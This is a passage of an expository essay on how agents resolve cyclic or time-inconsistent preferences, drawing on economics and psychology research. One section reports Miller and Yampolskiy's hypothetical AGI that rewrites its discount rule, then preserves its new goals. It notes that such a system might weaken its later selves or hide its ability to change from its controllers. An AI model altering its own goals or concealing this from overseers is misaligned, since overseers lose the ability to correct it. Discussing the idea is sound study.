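4. It comes to c over d, which it already has, and stops with the ranking c, a, b, d.

If b over c had been first on the list, the agent would have added it, skipped a over b, and finished with the ranking b, c, a, d.

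Similarly, the unlosing academic accepts each preference unless it would complete a cycle, so she keeps the ones she considers first. But she takes them in whatever order the universities happen to write to her, while the streaming service could start with the user's firmest preferences. An agent that cares more about some of its preferences than others has a good reason to consider those first.

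### Fitting scores to preferences

If the agent can say how strong each preference is, it can also spread the inconsistency over all of them instead of dropping one. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2010), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, developed a method called HodgeRank for ranking things such as films from incomplete ratings. It gives each option x a score s(x), and chooses the scores that make the following sum as small as possible:

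sum over all compared pairs of (s(x) − s(y) − m(x, y))²

Here m(x, y) is the strength of the preference for x over y. If the preferences are consistent in strength as well as direction, the scores reproduce them exactly. Otherwise the scores leave out part of the preferences, and that part consists entirely of cycles.

Suppose the academic would pay $60 to have A instead of B, $30 to have B instead of C, and $30 to have C instead of A. When the agent has compared every pair, an option's score is the sum of its margins over the other options, divided by the total number of options. A scores (60 − 30)/3 = 10, B scores (30 − 60)/3 = −10, and C scores (30 − 30)/3 = 0.

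| Preference | Strength | Difference in scores | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | $60 | 20 | 40 |
| B over C | $30 | −10 | 40 |
| C over A | $30 | −10 | 40 |

The resulting ranking is A, C, B. It keeps her strongest preference but reverses the other two, so it isn't one of the three rankings that require the fewest changes. The two methods can give different rankings because one counts how many preferences are reversed, while the other weighs each reversal by the strength of the preference.

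Jiang and colleagues use the leftover part as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. The squares of the three strengths add up to 5,400, and the squares of the score differences add up to 600. The scores therefore account for about 11 per cent of her preferences, and the cycle for the rest. Jiang and colleagues would conclude that she has no reasonable overall ranking. They point out that a cycle is not necessarily a mistake, since someone who judges options by several criteria can easily have one.

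With more options, the leftover part can also show where the inconsistency lies. Jiang and colleagues imagine many gourmets who can't agree on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. A ranking of all six foods would reliably place the second group above the first, but the order within each group would be unreliable.

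HodgeRank is fast, and if the comparisons link all the options together, it gives a single set of scores, apart from the choice of zero. But if all three of the academic's preferences are equally strong, every contract gets the same score, so she would be indifferent between them. This result is consistent and avoids having to pick one of three rankings, but it discards all three of her preferences when discarding one would have been enough.

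Both methods can also reverse a preference that was not obviously part of the problem. Consider someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to both yoghurt and cheese, and both yoghurt and cheese to apples. She has never compared yoghurt with cheese. Her preference for apples over pears belongs to two cycles, one through yoghurt and one through cheese, so reversing it is the smallest change that removes both. This puts pears first and apples last. HodgeRank gives the same result, with scores of ¼ for pears, 0 for yoghurt and cheese, and −¼ for apples.

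niplav thought that a good method should preserve groups of options that the agent already ranks consistently, as this person does with fruit. In samples of graphs with seven options, such a group survived on average in about 93 per cent of the repairs that made the fewest changes, and in about 83 per cent of those that HodgeRank produced. niplav judged the methods by seven criteria in all and found that two of them are incompatible, so no method could satisfy every one.

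### When the order makes no difference

Neither of these methods takes any account of when the agent formed each preference. For an agent that simply goes on choosing, economists have worked out exactly when order matters. In 1973 the economist Charles Plott introduced a condition known as path independence. In its simplest form, the agent should be able to divide the options into two groups in any way, choose one from each, and then choose between the winners, without affecting the result. If C(S) is what the agent chooses from a set S, and S₁ and S₂ are the two groups, then

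C(S) = C({C(S₁), C(S₂)}).

The academic can't meet this condition. If she first chooses between A and B, she picks A and then picks C over A. If she first chooses between B and C, she picks B and ends up with A. If she first chooses between A and C, she picks C and ends up with B. An agent that picks a single option from each set meets the condition for every set and every way of dividing it if and only if the agent maximises some transitive and complete ranking without ties.

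Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A model of choice from lists*, applied the same idea to people who see their options in sequence, such as a job seeker whose offers arrive one at a time. Such a chooser may pick a different option from the list (a, b) than from (b, a). Their version of the condition, partition independence, requires that cutting a list in two at any point, choosing from each part and then choosing between the winners gives the same result as choosing from the whole list. They proved that this is equivalent to requiring that deleting an unchosen option never changes the choice.

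They also proved that a chooser satisfies partition independence only if she has a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties, and uses the order of the list only to break ties. For example, an employer might grade all the applicants and hire whichever of the top-graded ones applied first. She could instead hire the last of them, or use "first" for one grade and "last" for another. But she has to use the same rule every time within a single grade.

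The proof starts by showing the chooser each pair in both orders. If she picks the same option both times, she prefers it. Otherwise, she always picks the first option or always picks the last, and the two are tied. Rubinstein and Salant then show that these preferences and ties form a single ranking.

Someone who takes the first acceptable option, or the last option if none is acceptable, also satisfies the condition. In effect, she sorts options into only two grades, acceptable and unacceptable. Order still strongly affects which option she gets, but never its grade. Order invariance is a stronger condition that requires her to pick the same option however the list is arranged. She can meet it only if her ranking has no relevant ties.

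Even when an agent's preferences are consistent, the order of the options can affect its choice, depending on how it uses those preferences. In one of the procedures that Rubinstein and Salant describe, the chooser holds on to one option at a time and gives it a bonus when comparing it with the next. Suppose a job seeker ranks jobs purely by salary but will give up an offer only for one that pays over $1,500 more. If offers of $51,000, $52,000 and $53,000 arrive in that order, she rejects the second and accepts the third. If the $52,000 offer comes first, she rejects the other two and ends up with $1,000 less.

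Yildiz (2016), in *List-rationalizable choice*, analyses a chooser who gives no such bonus and who compares the first two options on a list, then the winner with the third, and so on to the end. The order of the list doesn't affect the choice if the chooser's preferences are transitive, but it can if they are cyclic. The academic, for example, will choose whichever of the three contracts comes last, because the winner of the first comparison always loses to the remaining contract.

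The list may be private, an order in which a person considers the options without anyone else seeing it, perhaps starting with a familiar one. Yildiz shows how an observer can sometimes infer that order from her choices. For example, if the academic picks C from all three contracts, she must have considered C last.

In separate work, Salant models the chooser as a simple machine and measures a rule's complexity by the number of internal states the machine needs. He proves that any rule simpler than maximising utility produces framing effects. The best compromises between utility and simplicity favour options near the beginning or end of a list. A chooser with limited memory might therefore sensibly accept some order effects, much as people do, instead of using a more complex procedure to remove them.

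### Adjusting preferences and principles together

All these procedures start from the agent's preferences. A person thinking about what she wants would probably also consult her principles, and might revise those too. In moral philosophy, she reaches reflective equilibrium when she has adjusted her principles and her particular judgements until they agree.

The academic might adopt the principle that each step up in rank is worth a fixed sum. Moving from C to B, or from B to A, takes her up one step and costs her $500 in salary. If a step is worth more than $500, the principle ranks the contracts A, B, C, and she has to give up her preference for C over A. If it is worth less, the principle ranks them C, B, A, and she has to give up her preferences for A over B and B over C. Giving the two steps different values would not let her keep all three preferences, because the preferences for A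 over B and B over C require each step to be worth more than $500, while the preference for C over A requires the two together to be worth less than $1,000.

She could also decide that a step is worth exactly $500. Her principle and her preferences would then agree, but she would no longer prefer any of the three contracts to another, because all would be equally good.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), an interview about his research, Armstrong objects to reflective equilibrium because an agent can reach it very easily by having completely flat or very simple preferences. He thinks the risk of losing preferences worth keeping outweighs any simplicity or elegance gained by pushing people towards equilibrium. Such simplification might go as far as it did in the series of improvements that ended with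 his imagined successor destroying all life to protect rocks.

Armstrong sees it as a warning sign when a procedure leads people with very different preferences to similar conclusions, because it must be discarding much of what distinguished them. This seems too strong as a general rule. People may also converge because they have all noticed the same mistake, and losing a preference that rested on a mistake is no great loss. Convergence also has an advantage, since the result wouldn't depend on accidents such as the order of people's choices. But convergence alone can't show whether a procedure has corrected a mistake or discarded information, and HodgeRank does lose information when it handles three equally strong preferences.

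Armstrong's alternative, which he calls a messy synthesis, starts from partial preferences, which are judgements about small pieces of the world, such as wanting to invite a particular friend to a film. By default, it adds preferences about the world together, since few of them are exact opposites. It treats preferences about what kind of person to be as more fragile and combines them more gently, so that none loses too much. A person's meta-preferences can override these defaults, within limits that ensure the process always produces an answer.

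Somebody still has to choose the defaults, and they will matter most when the person has no view about how to settle a conflict. If the academic has no idea which of her three preferences she would rather give up, the default would determine the choice between A, B and C, just as the order of the universities' offers did.

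## Economic models of tastes that change with time and past choices

The academic makes herself stay consistent with her earlier choices. Most people don't try to, and their tastes change as a reward comes closer or as they get used to what they consume. Economists have modeled both kinds of change.

### A plan that its maker abandons

The economist Strotz (1955) showed in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* that someone may not carry out the plan he liked best when he made it, even if everything happens as he expected. For example, he might care especially about drinking champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, or because it is tomorrow. Giving his birthday extra weight doesn't upset his plans, because the date stays the same. But giving a day extra weight because it is near can upset them, because its distance from today changes every day.

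In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) describe a man who knows on Monday that on Tuesday he will choose between 16 units of some good that day and 30 units on Wednesday. He divides the value of anything t days away by 1 + t, a simple form of hyperbolic discounting.

| Day of judgement | Value of 16 on Tuesday | Value of 30 on Wednesday | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
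| Monday | 16/2 = 8 | 30/3 = 10 | wait for the 30 |
| Tuesday | 16/1 = 16 | 30/2 = 15 | take the 16 |

His Monday and Tuesday rankings disagree, even though he learned nothing overnight and uses the same formula on both days. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that he still counts as rational by economists' usual definition, because his preferences are complete and transitive at each moment.

This wouldn't happen if he discounted at a constant rate. If he multiplied values by 0.6 for each day of delay, he would value the 30 units more on both days, at 10.8 against 9.6 on Monday and 18 against 16 on Tuesday. Strotz proved that when weights depend on distance from the present, only a constant rate guarantees that a person will always confirm his earlier plans. Everitt and colleagues' model of self-modifying agents uses a constant rate, the factor γ, which rules out this kind of conflict. But the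 axioms of rational choice don't require a constant rate, and when Paul Samuelson introduced constant-rate discounting in 1937, he stressed that his assumptions were arbitrary.

The good in the example also has to be something he can't borrow. If the units were dollars and a bank charged 1 per cent a day, he could borrow $29.70 on Tuesday against Wednesday's $30 and would have no reason to take the $16. Enjoyment and effort are harder to borrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes a woman who always intends to save for her retirement but, whenever she could contribute, prefers one more small indulgence first.

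### Three ways to treat one's later self

Strotz described three ways of dealing with this conflict. A spendthrift doesn't notice it and keeps making plans he will abandon. A person who precommits restricts his later choices or attaches a penalty to them. A consistent planner can't or doesn't restrict them, so he picks the best plan that he will follow. Later economists call the spendthrift naive and the other two sophisticated.

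To see how they differ, suppose someone also offers the man 9 units on Monday if he gives up Tuesday's choice, and that anyone who wants to precommit can give up half a unit on Monday to have the 16 units withdrawn.

| Agent | What he does | Value of the result on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Spendthrift | refuses the 9 because he expects to wait for the 30, then takes the 16 | 8 |
| Consistent planner | takes the 9 because he knows he wouldn't wait | 9 |
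| Precommitter | pays half a unit and gets the 30 | 9.5 |

A dealer could also exploit the spendthrift by charging him 1 unit on Monday to swap a claim to the 16 for a claim to the 30, and half a unit on Tuesday to swap back. He would lose money even though his preferences are not cyclic. The same could happen to the academic if her ranking changed between trades.

Strotz himself precommitted by having his salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest. He thought people would precommit more often if they were surer of their future tastes and opportunities. Since they aren't, they will also pay to keep their options open.

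He suspected that most people start life overvaluing the near future and that their parents teach them to be thrifty. This training changes how some people discount the future, but it changes only the behavior of others, who still go on an occasional spending binge. Either kind of person could be thrifty for a year, so an observer has to look for lapses to tell whether someone's preferences have changed.

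### Rewriting the discount rule

People can't easily change how they discount the future, but a program might be able to. Miller and Yampolskiy consider an artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with broad intellectual abilities, that starts with the 1/(1 + t) rule. Omohundro had allowed that an agent might change its goals to influence other agents. Miller and Yampolskiy argue that an agent with this rule should treat its later selves as other agents to influence.

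It can do so by replacing its rule with 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the number of days since the change. If it makes the change on Monday, m is 1 on Tuesday. The 16 units are worth 16/2 = 8 and the 30 units are worth 30/3 = 10, as they were on Monday, so it waits.

In Strotz's terms, the program has replaced weights that depend on distance from today with weights attached to calendar dates, which permanently removes the conflict. By Omohundro's argument for goal preservation, the program now has a reason to keep the new weights. It had the same reason to rewrite its code in the first place, because leaving the old formula alone would have let its preferences change.

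But if the program rewrites itself on Tuesday instead, m is 0 that day, and it takes the 16. It is just as consistent from then on. A longer delay in rewriting has a larger effect. Suppose that 99 days after that Monday, the program can have 16 units at once or 17 the next day. If it rewrote itself on the Monday, it compares 16/100 = 0.160 with 17/101 = 0.168 and waits for the 17. If it rewrites itself only on the day of the choice, it compares 16 with 17/2 = 8.5 and takes the 16. As with the academic's possible rankings, avoiding money pumps gives no reason to prefer one version to the other.

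Strotz didn't think anyone could settle this by appealing to what the person wants, because over time the individual is "an infinity of individuals". He compared them to brothers who take turns managing a family estate, each with his own favourites. He would trust a person to plan saving and spending for the period starting a couple of years ahead, but not to divide resources between now and later, because people weight distant dates more equally. On Monday, the man gives day 100 a weight of 1/101 and day 101 a weight of 1/102. Strotz's advice is sensible for someone who already thinks that impatience is a mistake, but Tuesday's self doesn't think so.

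Miller and Yampolskiy also give reasons why the program might not rewrite itself. Its designers may have made this impossible, or it may find it easier to constrain its later self in other ways, such as making that self less intelligent or less informed. It may also want to hide its ability to change from the people who control it. Counting the days could be a problem too, since a copy that travelled at close to the speed of light would return having counted fewer days, and might want different things.

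They knew of no earlier model of an agent that could pay to make its preferences consistent over time. Hayashi (2025) has since modelled a person who invests in her own time preference and tastes according to layers of meta-preferences. The question of which self should decide then arises at those layers instead.

### Tastes that follow consumption

Past consumption can also change a person's preferences. In *Notes on endogenous change of tastes* (1971), the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker began a theory of such changes that he developed for decades. In its simplest version, a person's tastes this week depend on what she consumed last week.

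Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, calls preferences adaptive if a person who prefers y to x when she is used to x would always still prefer y to x if she were used to y. For example, if someone living in Berlin would rather live in Paris, she will still prefer Paris once she has moved there. But someone who prefers Berlin while living in Berlin might prefer Paris if she lived in Paris. Adaptive preferences therefore lean towards what a person already has. Fixed preferences are a special case in which this lean is zero.

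An improvement sequence is a series of options in which a person who is used to any one option prefers the next. Von Weizsäcker asked when such a sequence could lead back to its starting point.

The following example isn't his, but it fits his definitions. A woman spends $20 a week on coffee and tea, which both cost $1 a cup. She values a week with c cups of coffee and t cups of tea at

w ln c + ln t, where w = √(last week's coffee/last week's tea)

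and ln is the natural logarithm. The more coffee she has been drinking, the more weight she gives it. The best she can do with this formula is to spend w dollars on coffee for every dollar she spends on tea. If she starts with 16 coffees and 4 teas, w is 2, so the next week she buys about 13.3 coffees and 6.7 teas.

| Week | Coffee | Tea | √coffee + √tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 6.23 |
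| 3 | 11.7 | 8.3 | 6.30 |
| 4 | 10.9 | 9.1 | 6.32 |
| eventually | 10 | 10 | 6.32 |

She would also end up with ten of each if she started with 4 coffees and 16 teas. The last column rises throughout, and it provably rises with every improvement she could make, including ones that cost more than $20. So no improvement sequence can bring her back to where she started.

The sequence can, however, lead her to something she would have refused at the start. Suppose the woman has 16 coffees and 4 teas a week, and someone offers her 4 coffees and 24 teas instead. By her present tastes, her current drinks are worth about 6.9 and the offer about 6.0, so she refuses. But she would accept 12 coffees and 8 teas. Once used to that, she would accept 8 coffees and 14 teas, and after that the 4 coffees and 24 teas, though no similar series of offers could lead her back.

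### What the theorem requires

In this example, √coffee + √tea is what von Weizsäcker calls a quasi-utility, written V. V stays fixed even though her tastes change, and V(y) is greater than V(x) exactly when some improvement sequence leads from x to y. V also describes what she buys in the long run. If coffee fell to 50 cents a cup, she would first buy two coffees for every tea, but the ratio would rise to four as her tastes adapted.

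Von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, proved that such a function exists if there are no cycles. In that paper, though, he used the term "adaptive" for the absence of cycles itself. In 2013 he defined the two separately and proved a link in each direction, under different conditions:

- If preferences are adaptive, there are no cycles, as long as preferences are continuous, more of everything is always better, and a regularity condition holds.
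- If there are no cycles, V exists and preferences are adaptive, as long as preferences are continuous, more of everything is always better, and what a person buys in the long run at given prices doesn't depend on her initial tastes.

The published summary of von Weizsäcker's *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014) leaves out these conditions and says that improvement sequences have no cycles if and only if preferences are adaptive. As a general statement, this is false, as his own three-option example from 2013 shows. Here the options are cities:

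| Current home | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Athens | Berlin, Athens, Copenhagen |
| Berlin | Copenhagen, Berlin, Athens |
| Copenhagen | Athens, Copenhagen, Berlin |

Someone with these tastes has a consistent ranking in each city and never regrets her latest move, but she moves from Athens to Berlin, then to Copenhagen, and then back to Athens. The regularity condition excludes such cycles by requiring, roughly, that if a person can improve from x to y and then from y to z, some mixture of x and z would also work as the middle step. Coffee and tea can be mixed, but the example doesn't allow her to live in a mixture of Athens and Copenhagen. The theorem therefore applies better to weekly shopping than to choices between careers or cities.

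Von Weizsäcker's original 1971 proof covered only two goods. He conjectured that a long-run utility function would exist more generally, but Pollak (1976), in *Habit formation and long-run utility functions*, gave a counterexample. Pollak showed that for a simple linear type of habit, a long-run utility function exists only if the person's short-run purchases come from a utility function that adds up a separate term for each good. The 2005 theorem covers any number of goods, but only because it assumes there are no cycles.

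The condition about long-run purchases matters as well. Suppose the coffee drinker's habits are stronger, so that w is the square of last week's ratio instead of its square root. If she starts with 12 coffees and 8 teas, the ratio goes from 1.5 to 2.25 to about 5, and she ends up drinking almost nothing but coffee. She ends up with almost nothing but tea if she starts with 8 coffees and 12 teas. Her starting point decides which drink she ends up with, even though her preferences are still adaptive and there are still no cycles.

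Even where V exists, it doesn't measure how much she likes anything. Von Weizsäcker wanted to use it to judge economic progress, assuming that people prefer a path of improvements to standing still even when they know their tastes will change along the way. Christoph Vanberg's *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty* finds this plausible for learning the piano but much less so for acquiring a taste for alcohol or tobacco. Vanberg also warns that treating V as a measure of what is truly better could justify forcing people to accept things they don't want. V ranks 4 coffees and 24 teas above 16 coffees and 4 teas, but the woman who has the 16 coffees would refuse that exchange, even though she might agree to each of the smaller steps between them.

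### A taste for novelty

Von Weizsäcker calls preferences "anti-adaptive" if getting used to something makes a person value it less. Suppose the woman is now easily bored, and w is last week's tea divided by last week's coffee. After 16 coffees and 4 teas, w is ¼, so she buys 4 coffees and 16 teas. The week after, w is 4, so she buys 16 coffees and 4 teas. Each change is an improvement by her tastes at the time, but after two weeks she is back where she started. No quasi-utility can rank the two baskets, since each would have to rank higher than the other.

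If she is less easily bored, and w is the square root of that ratio, her coffees go from 16 to 6.7, 11.7 and 9.1, and settle at 10. Her preferences still contain a cycle, even though her tastes seem stable when she can choose freely. If a seller offered only the two lopsided baskets, she would alternate between them and pay for each change.

Like the agent that enjoys going around its cycle, though, the bored woman may have lost nothing, because she may simply like variety.

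### One preference or many

In their 1977 defence of stable preferences, Stigler and Becker proposed that everyone has the same tastes, and that people differ only in their circumstances and in what they have built up through experience. Someone who has listened to a lot of music is better at enjoying it, so she gets more out of an hour's listening than a beginner does, though both want enjoyment equally. Similarly, the coffee drinker could have built up skill at enjoying coffee. Her formula, w ln c + ln t, never changes if it includes last week's cups.

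According to *Accounting for Changing Tastes* (Jacobs, 2016), economists have mostly dealt with unstable tastes by adding variables to the utility function. This is always possible when tastes depend on past consumption, because a rule that turns past consumption into present tastes is itself a fixed function of past and present consumption. The bored woman's cycles also disappear, because she has a single ranking in which coffee after tea and coffee after coffee are different options.

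Von Weizsäcker thinks economists have kept assuming fixed preferences because they need an unchanging standard for judging how well an economy works. He makes the same complaint about theories of meta-preferences, which assume that the meta-preferences are fixed. But his objection concerns economists' motives, and it could still be correct to describe changing tastes in terms of fixed underlying preferences.

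Armstrong proposed a more modest redescription in *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction*. He might prefer apples during the week and oranges at weekends, or prefer oranges only if he has eaten apples all week. The preference is easy to test because it includes the condition. If he chooses apples on a Saturday, he doesn't have the preference he described. It would no longer be easy to test if he could explain the apples by adding a new condition afterwards.

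A person may also be wrong about her own conditions. Armstrong imagines someone who wants apples today and expects to want them tomorrow, but who will want oranges instead. He takes this as a strong practical reason to assess preferences over time instead of at a single moment. Such mistakes also make the redescription harder to check, because a failed forecast could mean either that her taste changed or that she had a stable taste for variety without knowing it.

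No choice could refute the bare claim that some fixed preference lies behind a person's behaviour. To refute a particular version, researchers must specify beforehand what the stock is, how to measure it and how much the person cares about the future. If two people with the same experience, income and prices then choose differently, they don't both have the single preference that Stigler and Becker proposed. The same applies to one person who chooses differently at two times when these are all the same.

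An announced price rise would provide another test. Suppose a café says coffee will cost twice as much next month. Someone who has a fixed preference over whole histories and cares about next month has a reason to drink less coffee now, because the habit is about to become expensive. Von Weizsäcker's consumer considers only her present tastes and won't react until the price goes up. A defender of fixed preferences could reply that she has a fixed preference that gives next month no weight, but then she shouldn't be saving money for next month either.

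Strotz's precommitter is harder to redescribe. He pays on Monday to lose an option that he would be free to refuse on Tuesday, which makes no sense if he has a single ranking of outcomes and expects to act on it. Perhaps he does have a single ranking but finds temptation unpleasant and pays to avoid it. Reducing the 16 units to 14 would help test this. Strotz's precommitter would then prefer to wait on Tuesday, by 15 to 14, so he would pay nothing to have the 14 withdrawn, while a man who dislikes being tempted might still pay.

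## How order and wording change what people choose, and whether the change lasts

Strotz's man changes his mind because Tuesday arrives, and von Weizsäcker's coffee drinker changes hers because of what she drank last week. In experiments, people also choose differently when the only change is in the wording of the options, their order, or what people believe they chose earlier. Most of these experiments end within an hour, so they can show that a choice changes but not that the change lasts. Preference drift has to last, so the evidence for it comes from the few experiments that test the same people again days or years later.

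### Lives saved and lives lost

In *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group read about the same two programmes in terms of deaths. With the first, 400 people would die for certain, and with the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

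The two groups had the same programmes to choose from, since 200 survivors out of 600 means 400 deaths. But 72 per cent of the group that read about lives saved chose the certain programme, compared with only 22 per cent of the group that read about deaths. No utility function for the number of survivors fits both majorities, because preferring the certain programme requires u(200) > ⅓u(600) + ⅔u(0) and preferring the gamble requires the opposite inequality.

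*A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) identifies Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory as the leading explanation. In this theory, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life matters less to them than the one before. Suppose that saving n lives has a value of √n and losing n lives has a value of −√n. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth √200 = 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth ⅓ × √600 = 8.2, so the certain programme looks better. Losing 400 people for certain is worth −√400 = −20, while a two-thirds chance of losing 600 is worth ⅔ × −√600 = −16.3, so the gamble looks better. Losses also weigh more heavily than gains in prospect theory, but this doesn't affect the choice here, because it would multiply both negative values by the same amount.

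The original effect was unusually large. The 1981 percentages correspond to a Cohen's d of about 1.2, where d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. The Many Labs project repeated the experiment with 6,344 people in 36 samples and got 0.62. Piñon and Gambara (2005), in *A META-ANALYTIC REVIEW OF FRAMMING EFFECT*, combined studies from 1997 to 2003 and got 0.44 for risky choices. Kühberger concludes from several such analyses that varying the task changes the size of the effect but does not eliminate it.

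The largest replication took place while people were facing a real disease. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* (Rachev, Han and colleagues, 2021) analysed answers from 88,181 people in 47 countries to an online survey conducted between March and May 2020. The framing effect was larger than in Many Labs, and larger among people who reported more stress or more worry about the virus. Who answered may partly explain the difference from Many Labs, because the survey recruited participants through social media and nearly three quarters of them were women.

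The table below uses percentages from two papers. *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences* describes the data from the same survey, and *Online panels in social science research* compares two pools of paid participants, Mechanical Turk and Prime Panels.

| Who answered | Chose the certain option (lives saved) | Chose the certain option (deaths) | Gap in percentage points |
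|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 1981 | 72% | 22% | 50 |
| Global survey, 2020 | 66.2% | 36.5% | 29.7 |
| Mechanical Turk workers | 73.7% | 41.0% | 32.7 |
| Prime Panels members who passed a screening test | 63.7% | 37.1% | 26.6 |

About a quarter of the Mechanical Turk workers said they had seen the problem before, but the size of the effect did not depend on whether they had. The effect varied by country. In the 2020 survey, the gap was about 41 points among Australians and 19 among Czechs.

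Each person in these experiments sees only one version of the question, so a gap of 30 points means that at least 30 per cent of people would change their answer if someone reworded it. The true share could be much higher, because some people might prefer the certain option only when they read about deaths, and they would cancel out others who did the reverse. The percentages from 2020 are compatible with anything from 30 to 97 per cent. Kühberger treats the 75 per cent or so who made the typical choice in the original experiment as the people who showed the effect, and the rest as people who did not. This doesn't follow, because if 75 per cent of each group made the typical choice, as few as half of people might change their answer if they saw the other version.

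The obvious solution is to give both versions to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four framing effects on moral judgement, and argue that comparing separate groups is not enough to estimate the extent of such effects accurately. They conclude that their results strengthen the case that some moral judgements are unreliable. But people who notice that they are answering the same question twice may make their answers match.

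Some researchers doubt that the two versions of the disease problem describe the same options. A programme described as saving 200 people might save others too, since the description leaves out the remaining 400. Someone who reads it that way has a good reason to prefer it to a programme under which 400 people die, and her change of mind isn't a framing effect by the strict definition. Rachev and colleagues count this among the major explanations still in contention. It may account for some of the gap and would make people's choices more sensible, but it wouldn't make them easier for someone else to predict from a single version of the question.

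None of this shows that the wording has a lasting influence, because the participants chose only once. Wording seems to matter less when people can judge a product for themselves instead of relying on its label. Kühberger reports that labels such as "80 per cent lean" on mince affect people's judgements less, or not at all, once they have tried the product.

### The order of moral cases

In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported an experiment in which people judged related moral cases in different orders. The participants included other academics, people outside universities, and more than 300 professional philosophers, who might be expected to give the same answers in any order after years of thinking about such problems. In one pair of cases, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Someone can save them in the first case by diverting the trolley onto a track where it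 will kill one person, and in the second by pushing one person into its path.

Most people find the diversion more acceptable than the push. But people who have just judged the push tend to rate the diversion as worse than they otherwise would, which brings their two ratings closer together. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found order effects of about the same size in philosophers and non-philosophers.

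They also asked participants about general principles that bear on the cases. One was the doctrine of the double effect, which says it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than to cause the same harm as a foreseen side effect. The philosophers' opinions of such principles depended substantially on the order in which they had just seen the cases. A philosopher who has judged the push and the diversion differently has more reason to look for a principle that separates them than one who has judged them alike. This result is more serious than a shift in one rating because a philosopher can apply the principle to cases that weren't in the experiment.

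Order effects are also a problem for reflective equilibrium. If the order of the cases has influenced both a person's principles and her judgements, the agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right. Two philosophers who start with the same views could reach different but consistent positions because one of them read the footbridge case first.

In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to remove the effects of order and wording. They made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. This reduced neither the order effects in the trolley problem nor the framing effect in a version of the disease problem. Philosophers who said they were experts on these issues were just as susceptible, and so were those who said they'd had a stable opinion beforehand. Because everyone gave all their answers in one sitting, the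 experiments show that a principle can change within minutes, but not whether the philosophers still held the changed principle the next day.

### Prices that start from a random number

The academic's final ranking was consistent but depended on the order of the universities' offers. In 2003, the economists Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec found a similar pattern in the prices people were willing to pay, and called it coherent arbitrariness. They showed 55 business students a few products, including a cordless keyboard, and asked the students whether they would buy each one at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product.

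Students whose digits were in the lowest fifth offered about $16 on average for the keyboard, and those in the highest fifth offered about $56. This is an anchoring effect, in which an irrelevant number pulls later estimates towards it. Yet each student's prices were sensible in relation to each other. For example, nearly all the students would pay more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball. Someone who checked only whether a student's prices were consistent would have found little wrong with them, even though they depended on an irrelevant number.

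Later experiments suggest that prices are harder to move than this. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis used the same procedure in 2012 and found very weak anchoring effects on common products and none on lotteries. In 2014 Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated another of the original experiments, in which people named a price for listening to an unpleasant noise. They found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. People probably construct some prices on the spot, especially for things they have never bought, but a random number is unlikely to triple what most shoppers will pay for familiar goods. The original experiment also doesn't show that a student who offered $56 would offer the same amount a month later.

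### Whether choosing something makes people like it more

A past choice is more likely to have a lasting influence, because a person can remember making it. Psychologists have studied this since the 1950s with the free-choice experiment, which *I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes in three steps. Participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated equally, and then rate everything again. They typically rate the chosen item higher than before, the rejected one lower, or both. The usual explanation is that choosing between two equally attractive things makes people uncomfortable, and they relieve the discomfort by deciding that the one they picked was better all along.

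In 2010 the economist Keith Chen and the psychologist Jane Risen proved that this result would appear even if nobody's preferences changed. Their proof assumes only that ratings measure liking imperfectly and that people tend to choose what they like more.

Suppose a woman rates a toaster and a kettle at 6 each, but her true liking for each is equally likely to be 5 or 7. She chooses the one she truly likes more, or picks at random if she likes them equally. For simplicity, suppose her second ratings are accurate.

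| True liking for the toaster | True liking for the kettle | Second rating of the chosen item | Second rating of the rejected item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Average | | 6.5 | 5.5 |

Her liking for both items stayed the same, though the chosen one seems to have gained half a point and the rejected one to have lost as much. Her choice revealed a difference that the first ratings did not show.

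Chen and Risen also had some people rate the items twice before choosing. Even in this group, the ratings of items people later chose rose relative to those of items they later rejected, although the choice came too late to affect either rating. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, complained that researchers were still publishing results from the traditional design without dealing with this problem.

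Researchers can avoid this flaw in two main ways. They can subtract the apparent change in a group that chooses last, or they can make the choice independent of what people already liked. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* takes the second approach and reports that even arbitrary choices made people like the faces they chose more. In 2021, a meta-analysis by Hadas Enisman and colleagues of experiments that avoid the flaw found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. Choosing something therefore seems to make people like it more, though by less than the older experiments suggested.

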